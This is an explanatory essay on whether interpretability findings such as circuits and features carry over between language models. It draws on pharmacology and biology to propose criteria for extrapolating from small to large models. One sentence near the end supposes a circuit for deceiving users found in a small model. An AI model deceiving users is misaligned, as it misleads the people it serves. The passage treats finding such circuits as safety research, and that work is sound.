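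2. Give it prompts where the word "for" appears in another role, such as in a comment. Let $B$ be the set of neurons active on all of these.
3. Calculate the share of the first set that responds to the loop but not merely to the word:

$$\text{concept fraction} = \frac{|A \setminus B|}{|A|}.$$

If 1,000 neurons respond to the loop and 800 of those also respond to the word in a comment, the concept fraction is 0.2.

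The concepts ranked similarly in the two models, with correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But the concept fraction was highest around layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 of 32 in DeepSeek, for both languages. For six Python keywords, including `import` and `break`, Qwen had a burst of active neurons in layers 2 and 3, while DeepSeek had almost none until layers 10 to 12, after which the number rose steadily. Wilam concludes that different models have dedicated circuitry for the same concepts, but that where it is and how it develops across layers differ.

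Both halves of this conclusion need further checks. The shared ranking may partly reflect the languages themselves, because a word with many uses, such as "for", is harder to separate from the concept it expresses in any model. Running the method on untrained networks would show how much of the agreement comes from the prompts alone.

The difference in location could partly reflect the method. The threshold for counting a neuron as active was an activation magnitude above 0.5 in every model, so a model with smaller activations in its early layers would appear to start late. DeepSeek's peak also falls in layers where, at least for the six keywords, hardly any neurons passed the threshold, so a few neurons could determine the fraction. Wilam tested the neurons by ablation only in Qwen and only for Python, where the expected effect was clear for four concepts, weak for two and absent for `break`.

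A real difference in location would not be surprising, because locations can shift even within one developer's models. Induction heads formed in the last layer of Olsson and colleagues' small attention-only models, but most formed in the first half of the layers in their 24- and 40-layer models.

### Induction without attention heads

A stricter test is to compare a transformer with a model that has no attention heads, such as Mamba. Mamba reads text one token at a time and stores information from earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory called its state. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared Mamba-130M with Pythia-160M, a transformer trained on the same dataset with the same tokeniser.

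They trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of Pythia and Mamba and recorded when each feature was active over a million tokens. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most strongly with it. They also matched Pythia's features with those of two more closely related models, to estimate how much of any mismatch came from the difference in architecture.

| Compared with Pythia-160M | Average best correlation |
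|---|---|
| Mamba-130M | 0.74 |
| Pythia-160M trained from another seed | 0.76 |
| The same model with newly trained autoencoders | 0.81 |

Changing the design therefore reduced feature similarity only a little more than changing the seed did. But Mamba has twice as many layers, which gave each Pythia feature twice as many candidate matches and would raise the best correlation somewhat. The closest matches were also mostly simple features, such as those for a single word or punctuation mark. More complex features often correlated at only 0.3 to 0.8. Unlike the code concepts in Qwen and DeepSeek, the matched features tended to be at the same relative depth, with layer 6 of Pythia's 12 corresponding to about layer 12 of Mamba's 24.

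Wang, Ge and colleagues also used path patching to study how Mamba continues a sequence of the form "A B … A". A transformer records at B's position that A came before it. Mamba instead stores the pair in its state, mainly in layer 17. There, a small component that blends each token with its recent neighbours combines A and B and writes them to the state one position after B. When A appears again, the model uses A to retrieve B.

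Both models use the same algorithm, storing B together with the token before it and then looking it up, but the parts and their timing differ. Mamba has no heads to fill the transformer's component roles, and anyone who predicted that patching at B's own position would disrupt the state would have been off by one token. This comparison is qualitative and covers one small model of each kind.

### Circuits shared by image models

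Researchers have also compared circuits in vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and treat them much like tokens. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes similar curve circuits in an ordinary classifier, DINOv2 (trained on images without labels) and CLIP (trained to match images with captions). In each model, detectors for lines at different angles combine into a curve detector. The paper's evidence is a set of examples, and we can't tell from them how much of their circuitry the models share.

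The broader layout seems to depend on training. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) compares ViT-B/16 models trained in these three general ways. CLIP's concepts interact most densely in its deep layers, while the ordinary classifier builds concepts gradually, with each layer relying mainly on the one before.

In *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues measured the overlap between circuits directly. They trained one set of readable features to describe many layers of two large vision models at once, then looked for the features each model needs to recognise a class, such as rabbits. For each pair of models, a few hundred features appeared in both circuits, and these alone gave 89–98% of the full circuits' accuracy in both models.

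Hundreds of other features existed in both models but belonged to only one model's circuit. Two models can have the same feature and use it for different purposes, so matching features, as in the Mamba comparison, doesn't establish that the circuits match. As a practical test, Thasarathan and colleagues transferred a class from one model to another without further training. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the second model could use the transferred class.

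### What recurred, and at which level

| Study | What varied | What recurred | Level of the match | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhardia and colleagues | Family and size | Sensitivity to the first digits | Behaviour across families, component roles within Qwen | Where the answer becomes visible |
| Xu | Data and design, at about 1 billion active parameters | Heads with the expected attention patterns | Component roles, in part | Which heads matter most |
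| Yavuz | Family, at 1 to 1.7 billion parameters | Small groups of neurons that shift the answer | Component roles | How many neurons it takes |
| *Architecture, Not Scale* | Attention, data and size | Performance on the three tasks | Behaviour | Damage from each ablation |
| Chen and colleagues | Up to 10% of the training samples | Induction heads | Component roles | When the heads form |
| Wilam | Family, at about 7 billion parameters | Which concepts get dedicated neurons | Features | Layers and build-up |
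| Wang, Ge and colleagues | Design, with the same data | Many features and the induction method | Features and algorithm | Parts and timing |
| Thasarathan and colleagues | Vision model | Features that are enough to recognise a class | Features and part of the circuit | How each model uses other shared features |

The evidence is mixed on whether data matter more than architecture. Pythia and Mamba, which share their training text but not their architecture, were the closest match between language models. But OLMo and OLMoE also learned from similar text, and they relied on different heads for the same tasks. The two results could differ because the Mamba study mostly compared features, while Xu compared the effects of ablations. To separate the causes, researchers could train two architectures on each of two datasets and run the same tests on all four models.

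## What justifies carrying a finding from a small model to a large one

Suppose a researcher has worked out the indirect-object circuit in Pythia-160M and wants to know whether Pythia-12B, which is about 75 times larger, uses it too. Comparisons so far give no simple rule. Name-mover heads recur across much of the Pythia family, but models of equal size from different developers can depend on different heads. Toxicologists face a similar decision when they test a drug on animals before giving it to people, and philosophers of science have studied how they justify that decision.

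### The extrapolator's circle

The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the problem of extrapolation. Researchers have established a causal relationship in one system and want to know whether it holds in a target system that they can't study as thoroughly and that probably differs in relevant ways. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott reviews Steel's book *Across the Boundaries* with language model research in mind.

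Trott objects to the easiest policy, which is to assume that a finding carries over unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. The objection is that this makes extrapolation easiest to justify when we know least, since someone who has examined neither system knows of no differences between them. The policy also gives no guidance once we find a difference, and it would have failed for rhyming in Gemma-3-27B.

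A more careful researcher would first show that both systems work by the same mechanism, but that requires already knowing the target's mechanism, which would make extrapolation unnecessary. Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle.

Toxicologists can't ethically test poisons on people, but interpretability researchers can ablate heads in a large model if they have its weights. They are limited instead by cost, access to commercial models, and methods that become less reliable as models grow. Work on a small model can still save them effort if a small amount of evidence about the large model is enough to justify carrying the finding over. If they had to study the large model in full first, they would no longer need the small one.

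### Tracing a poison through three species

Steel's solution is to compare the two systems only at the stages where a difference would change the outcome, a method he calls comparative process tracing. His main example is aflatoxins, a group of poisons made by moulds. They cause cancer in rats, but experiments found no such effect in mice. People exposed to aflatoxins get cancer more often, but a trial to show that the poison is the cause would be unethical, so it matters whether people resemble rats or mice.

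Mice, rats and humans process aflatoxins in two phases. The first phase is similar in all three species, though fastest in mice. In the second, mice detoxify the product of the first phase very effectively, while rats and humans do not. This product binds to DNA in rat liver cells, which have unusually many mutations of a particular kind. The same kind of mutation appears in human cells in a dish. Rats are therefore a better guide to humans than mice are, although nobody has followed the whole process in a living person.

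The human cells also had more of the poison bound to their DNA than the rats' cells did, which on Steel's account is a reason to treat the effect in rats as a lower bound on the effect in humans. Trott points out that the human cells were in a dish while the rats' cells were in living animals, which could explain the difference.

The method works best if the process has a bottleneck. Let $X$ be the cause, $Y$ the outcome and $B$ a stage that every route from $X$ to $Y$ passes through. If an experimenter fixes $B$ at some value $b$, changing $X$ no longer matters:

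$$P(Y \mid \text{fix } B=b,\ X) = P(Y \mid \text{fix } B=b).$$

The experimenter can then compare the two systems from $B$ onwards and ignore how each of them produces $B$.

Transformers seldom have a built-in bottleneck, because the residual stream lets information travel around any particular head. To test whether some heads form a bottleneck, a researcher can hold their outputs fixed and change the input. If the answer still changes, information is reaching it by another route.

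### Counting cases, tracing descent and varying the systems

*Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* places Steel's method among four strategies. The crudest is to count the systems in which a finding holds and assume the next will be the same. The early history of statins, which lower cholesterol, shows the danger. In the 1970s the first statin had almost no effect on cholesterol in rats, and its manufacturer nearly abandoned it. Akira Endo and his colleagues then found that rats respond by making more of the enzyme the drug blocks. The drug worked in dogs and monkeys. Endo's explanation was much more useful than a tally of species would have been, because it indicated what kind of animal to test next.

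GPT-2 small's backup name movers compensate in a similar way. Most claims that a circuit is universal also began as counts of the models in which it appeared. Olsson and colleagues, for example, observed induction heads forming in 34 transformers. A high count is good evidence that a role is common, but it doesn't show where the pattern stops.

Biologists can also argue from common descent. Levy and Currie, in *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models*, illustrate this with the colossal squid, whose metabolism nobody has measured because it is rare and lives in the deep sea. Biologists have measured smaller squid in the same family. The inference takes two steps:

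1. If several related species share a trait, their common ancestor probably had it.
2. If the ancestor had it, another of its descendants probably kept it.

Biologists used data from relatives of the colossal squid, and a general model of how metabolism varies, to estimate that it needs little food and probably ambushes its prey.

Fine-tuned networks also permit this form of inference, which Levy and Currie consider almost unique to biology. Vicuna-7B and Goat-7B both retain the circuit for finding objects in boxes. Someone who had examined only those two models could infer that their shared base, Llama-7B, has the circuit, and then that another fine-tuned version has it too. The inference is weaker if the later training was extensive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) similarly notes that different environmental histories complicate any appeal to shared ancestry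 in animals. The inference is unavailable for Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B, because their circuits have no common ancestor.

The remaining strategy, robustness analysis, looks for the same result in systems that differ from one another as well as from the target. Suppose that the task does not favour a certain circuit, but that there is a 30% chance of some quirk in Pythia's training recipe producing it anyway. Five sizes of Pythia share the recipe, so there could still be a 30% chance of finding the circuit in all five. If three unrelated recipes each had their own 30% chance, the circuit would appear in all three only

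$$0.3^3 = 2.7\%$$

of the time. Agreement across recipes is therefore much harder to dismiss as a quirk.

A finding shared by GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and OLMo 1B could still depend on the models being small. Kaplan (2025), in *Repurposing model organisms in neuroscience*, argues that neuroscientists usually choose their animals for cost, convenience and historical convention, and that many of their studies are therefore a weak basis for extrapolation. GPT-2 small and Pythia are popular in large part for similar reasons. To justify carrying a finding to a large model, researchers need evidence that it holds across training recipes and doesn't fade as models grow, and an explanation for any model that breaks the pattern.

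### What convergence supports

Models trained separately from different recipes are closest to lineages that evolved the same trait independently. Currie, in *Comparative Thinking in Biology*, explains that if a trait evolved independently in several lineages that lived in the same kind of environment, biologists can expect it in another lineage from that environment. *Convergence as Evidence* (Currie 2013) treats the trait and the environment as a pair that has to be projected together. This inference can't be made for a trait with no known link to an environment.

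Even a strong selection pressure may fail to produce a trait, so knowing that the trait would be useful is not enough to predict that it will evolve. Predatory marsupials evolved dog-like skulls at least four times, but no known marsupial evolved a skull like a cat's, with its wide gap between the front and back teeth. One hypothesis is that marsupial molars all emerge from a single point on each side of the jaw, which leaves less room for specialisation. Another is that newborn marsupials need a strong jaw to reach the pouch, so the skull has to develop early.

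A network's training data and objective shape which circuits develop, within the limits of its architecture. There is good evidence that repetitive text encourages induction heads, because Pythia models formed them sooner when researchers duplicated such text in the training data. Another transformer trained on plenty of repetition should therefore form them too. Mamba, which has no attention heads, built the same lookup from other components. By contrast, modular addition doesn't favour any of the frequencies that a small network uses to compute it, so the task gives no reason to expect the same ones in a large network.

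A larger model can also learn a different solution to the same task. The smallest Qwen-3 models relied on a shortcut, always writing "a" instead of "an", while larger ones had the capacity to represent the upcoming noun before choosing the article. Before expecting a circuit to reappear in a larger model, a researcher should therefore ask whether it is a good solution at any size or only the best one a small model can implement.

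### The drug whose receptor matched

On 13 March 2006, six healthy volunteers in a drug trial received TGN1412, an antibody that activates immune cells called T cells through the receptor CD28. Macaques had tolerated doses 500 times higher. *Cancer immunotherapy trials* (Emens, Butterfield and colleagues, 2016) reports that macaque CD28 has the same sequence as the human receptor and binds the drug equally strongly. Within 16 hours all six men were in intensive care with a life-threatening release of cytokines, the signals immune cells use to activate one another. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* states that one man died, but Emens and colleagues report that all six survived. According to *Living in LALA land*, some suffered permanent injury.

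The cytokines came from effector memory T cells, which accumulate with exposure to infections. Macaque T cells of the relevant type lose CD28 as they turn into these cells, while human ones keep it, so the drug could act on these cells in the volunteers but not in the monkeys. Tests in laboratory rodents did not reveal the danger either, because rodents kept in clean rooms accumulate few effector memory cells and because the drug also activated other T cells in them that calm the immune response.

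Even a direct test on the target can mislead if the conditions are wrong. Researchers had tested the drug on human blood cells, which did not react, and it took years to find out why. T cells lose a low level of activation while they circulate in the blood, and they responded to the drug only after researchers had cultured them packed together, as they are in tissue. Emens and colleagues note that a starting dose based on the test with packed cells would have been 200 times lower.

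*Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* uses the trial to explain masking, in which other mechanisms in the target cancel or alter the effect of a shared mechanism. Scientists could not have predicted the outcome from the shared receptor alone, however well they understood it.

A large language model could mask a circuit found in a small model in several ways. In this invented example, the score is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's, and each mechanism adds to or subtracts from that score.

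| Model | Shared circuit | Everything else | Score | Score after ablating the shared circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | +3 | 0 | +3 | 0 |
| Large, with a second route | +3 | +4 | +7 | +4 |
| Large, with an opposing mechanism | +3 | −5 | −2 | −5 |
| Large, with a backup | +3 | 0, or +3 if the circuit fails | +3 | +3 |

All four models contain the circuit, and it contributes the same amount in each. But a researcher who predicted the effect of the ablation from the small model would expect the preference for the right name to disappear, and would be wrong about every large model. Isolating the circuit would not reveal this error, because doing so removes everything in the third column.

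Research on induction heads seems to have followed something like the second route. Olsson and colleagues used causal evidence from small models to support correlations in large ones, much as pharmacologists use strong animal experiments to support a weaker correlation in people. But Yin and Steinhardt's ablations later showed that few-shot learning in larger models depends much more on function vector heads than on induction heads.

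### Attempts to transfer circuits

Researchers have begun to test transfer directly. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tried to predict which parts of a large model matter from the parts that matter in a small one. Their method has four steps:

1. Score every attention head and MLP in the small model by its importance to a task. Call the list of scores $s_S$.
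2. Multiply the list by a matrix $W$ to get predicted scores for the large model's components, $\hat s_L = s_S W$.
3. Convert each prediction into a number $m$ between 0 and 1, and set each component of the large model to a mixture of its activation on the normal prompt and on a corrupted one:

$$m\,A_{\text{normal}} + (1-m)\,A_{\text{corrupted}}.$$

4. Adjust $W$ until the large model's output is close to normal even though most values of $m$ are low.

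In the most demanding test, Shao and colleagues trained $W$ on other tasks and then applied it to a new one. They ranked the large model's components by predicted importance, kept different fractions of them, and averaged the faithfulness across those fractions. An untrained $W$ scored about 0.25. The table compares the results for the indirect-object task with the score from analysing the large model directly.

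| Small model → large model | Transferred | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 1B → 3B | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3 1B → 8B | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3 3B → 8B | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B → 1.5B | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B → 3B | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B → 3B | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| GPT-2 small → medium | 0.25 | 1.42 |
| GPT-2 small → large | 0.25 | 1.30 |

Shao and colleagues emphasise the first pair, where the transferred circuits matched or beat direct analysis on most of the six tasks. They suggest that the small model gives a cleaner signal. But direct analysis of the 3-billion-parameter Llama barely beat chance on three of those tasks, including the indirect-object task, so it was easy to match there. When they scrambled the small model's scores before applying $W$, the indirect-object result fell only from 0.31 to 0.28, so the small model's circuit contributed little. It contributed much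 more on multiple-choice questions, where scrambling lowered the result from 0.48 to 0.27.

The transfer from Llama-3 3B to 8B is the clear success in the table. The models' shared origin may have helped, since Meta made the smaller one partly by pruning an 8-billion-parameter Llama. In GPT-2, transfer from small to medium failed completely, even though Merullo and colleagues had found most of the same component roles in both. So even when two models have heads that play the same role, a general map between their components may not match those heads to each other.

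The reported recovery rates also look better than they are. On multiple-choice questions, Shao and colleagues divide the best transferred score by the direct score and get 50% for Llama-3 1B to 8B and 28–33% for the Qwen pairs. A random map would already get about a quarter of the way to a direct score of 1. The share of the possible improvement over chance is

$$\frac{\text{transferred} - \text{random}}{\text{direct} - \text{random}},$$

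which is 34% for the Llama pair and only 6–14% for Qwen.

In one control, Shao and colleagues replaced $W$ with a fixed rule that matched layers by relative depth. The rule did no better than chance on any of the six tasks, so a circuit's relative depth in a small model may be a poor guide to where it is in a large one. They suggest that transfer weakens with size because larger models may compute in richer or more distributed ways. That would fit masking, but noisy importance scores could also explain the decline.

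Training $W$ for the indirect-object test required running about 55,000 prompts from other tasks through the large model, so transfer saves effort only if researchers reuse $W$ for many tasks.

### Moving features between sizes

Features seem easier to transfer than circuits. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, learned a map from one model's residual stream to another's:

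$$h_L \approx A\,h_S + b.$$

Researchers used such maps to move whole sparse autoencoders from smaller models to larger ones. Starting from a transferred autoencoder reduced the compute needed to train a new one by up to 50%. Probes and steering vectors (directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour) also transferred well. Features for meaning and features for text structure transferred differently, so success with one kind does not guarantee success with the other.

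*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) reports steering a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with vectors from a smaller model. Steering worked better when the researchers expressed a vector in terms of shared features before mapping it than when they mapped the original vector directly. These experiments are stronger evidence than a similarity score because they change what the large model does.

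Pythia-160M's residual stream has 768 dimensions and Pythia-12B's has 5,120, so whatever the map's matrix $A$ contains, its outputs can vary along at most 768 directions, or 15% of the larger stream. The map cannot find a counterpart for a feature that depends on one of the other directions. If a second mechanism in Pythia-12B masks the small model's circuit, the second mechanism's signals could lie in those directions. Transferring a feature also does not show which components read it.

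### Criteria for carrying a finding over

The evidence supports six criteria for carrying a finding from a small model to a large one. Researchers can judge the first four without access to the large model's weights, but the last two require limited access.

| Criterion | Good grounds | Poor grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Relation between the models | One model's weights come from the other | Different data, design and developer |
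| Level of the claim | An algorithm or a component role | A particular head, or the damage from removing it |
| Pressure from the task | A common skill that small models already perform about as well as large ones | A rare skill, or a shortcut that larger models can improve on |
| Recurrence | Several recipes and several sizes, with any exceptions explained | Several seeds of one small model |
| Check in the large model | Changing the signal at a tested bottleneck has the predicted effect | The two models give the same answers |
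| Search for masking | Ablating the circuit in the intact model has the predicted effect on varied prompts | Tests only of the isolated circuit |

Different claims need different criteria. Pharmacologists use yeast to study what statins do inside a cell, because yeast has two relatives of the human gene for the drugs' target. Yeast can't show whether a statin prevents heart disease, because it has no blood and its end product isn't cholesterol. Similarly, a large model can contain a name mover no matter how much masking occurs. But enough masking would keep the model's answer the same when the name mover is ablated, so the claim that ablation will change the answer needs all six criteria.

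How strong the evidence must be also depends on how it will be used. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* notes that regulators may reject a drug on a reasonable suspicion of harm but demand much more evidence before they accept that it works. If researchers found a circuit for deceiving users in a 3-billion-parameter model, they would have reason enough to look for it in a much larger one, even if they had poor grounds for expecting it there. Failing to find such a circuit in the small model would be very weak evidence that the large model is safe, because the small model may be unable to deceive anyone for long.

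### What to expect in Pythia-12B

Pythia-12B is a good test of the criteria because Tigges and colleagues measured how well it completes indirect-object sentences but did not look for its circuit. The two models are related by parallelism. Few training sentences resemble the task, but its parts are useful far more widely because text often repeats names and other words. All three links of the algorithm recurred in Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Pythia-12B learned the task more slowly than the mid-sized models, which is a reason for some caution.

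| Claim about Pythia-12B | Expectation | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Some heads copy a name to the output | Very likely | Name movers recur in Pythia, GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium |
| Earlier heads steer them away from the repeated name | Likely | This link recurs across Pythia, and S-inhibition heads mattered in OLMo 1B and OLMoE too |
| Induction heads do most of the work of detecting the repetition | Unlikely | They do in Pythia-160M, but larger Pythia models use duplicate-token heads |
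| Heads that suppress names make the model worse at the task | Unknown | Such heads had opposite effects in GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium |
| The roles are at the same relative depth | No good basis | Matching layers by depth did no better than chance in Llama |
| Ablating the same number of heads does similar damage | No good basis | Backups and redundant routes vary with size |

The S-inhibition heads are the natural place for a cheap check, because they connect the detection of the repeated name to the heads that copy the other one. The original sentence repeats "John", and a second version repeats "Mary":

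1. Calculate from the weights which of Pythia-12B's 1,440 attention heads would copy a name if they attended to it.
2. Run the original sentence, but replace one earlier head's contribution to the copying heads' queries with its value from the second version. Repeat this for each earlier head, and keep those that move attention from "Mary" to "John".
3. Run the second version while holding the selected heads at their values from the original. If the model still answers "Mary", they are a bottleneck. If it answers "John", information about the repetition also travels another way.

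This takes fewer than 3,000 tests of individual heads. Testing every connection would take far more, because Pythia-12B has about a million pairs of heads in different layers, compared with 9,504 in Pythia-160M. The check breaks the extrapolator's circle because the researcher already knows from the small model where to look. If the researcher finds no such heads in step 2, they should abandon the claim that the algorithm carried over, however often it recurred in smaller models.

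The researcher would next look for masking. They could ablate all the copying heads together to see whether others take over, then look for components that push strongly towards the wrong name. The prompts should include sentences that repeat both names, since GPT-2 small's isolated circuit behaved differently from the full model on those. They should also include long documents with many characters, because short template sentences may not trigger some mechanisms, just as laboratory rodents kept in clean rooms never developed the dangerous cells.

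Most of these expectations would be weaker for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters and differs from Pythia in design, tokeniser and training data. A model would still do better on the task by avoiding the repeated name, so that part of the algorithm is a reasonable first guess. Sun and Toneva's low similarity scores between Pythia and GPT-2, which is much closer to Pythia than DeepSeek-V3 is, are a reason not to expect more. Pythia's circuit would give a researcher a list of roles to look for in DeepSeek-V3, but very little evidence that they are there.

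### If software can analyse every model

Trott argues that a theory of when findings generalise would still matter even if automated tools could find the circuits in any new model, for two reasons. Such a theory describes what makes models alike, which is worth knowing for its own sake and is a sign of progress in the field. Automated analysis would also produce huge numbers of separate results, and researchers would need common terms to compare them.

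Trott's replies support the theory more than the practice of extrapolating. If a tool could reliably analyse a large model, its results would be better evidence about that model than anything found in Pythia-160M. Levy and Currie make a similar point about biology. Researchers who look for a fly gene directly in another species use what they know about the fly to guide their search, but they are no longer extrapolating from it.

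Tools for finding circuits are not yet reliable enough for researchers to study large models without guidance from smaller ones. Repeated automatic searches of Pythia-1.4B disagreed about most connections, and Shao and colleagues' direct analysis of a 3-billion-parameter Llama barely beat chance on half their tasks. A circuit from a smaller model gives researchers a specific prediction to test, which helps them tell a real mechanism from an artefact of the search. Better tools could remove this need, but a developer deciding whether to train a model ten times larger would still have only the smaller ones to examine.
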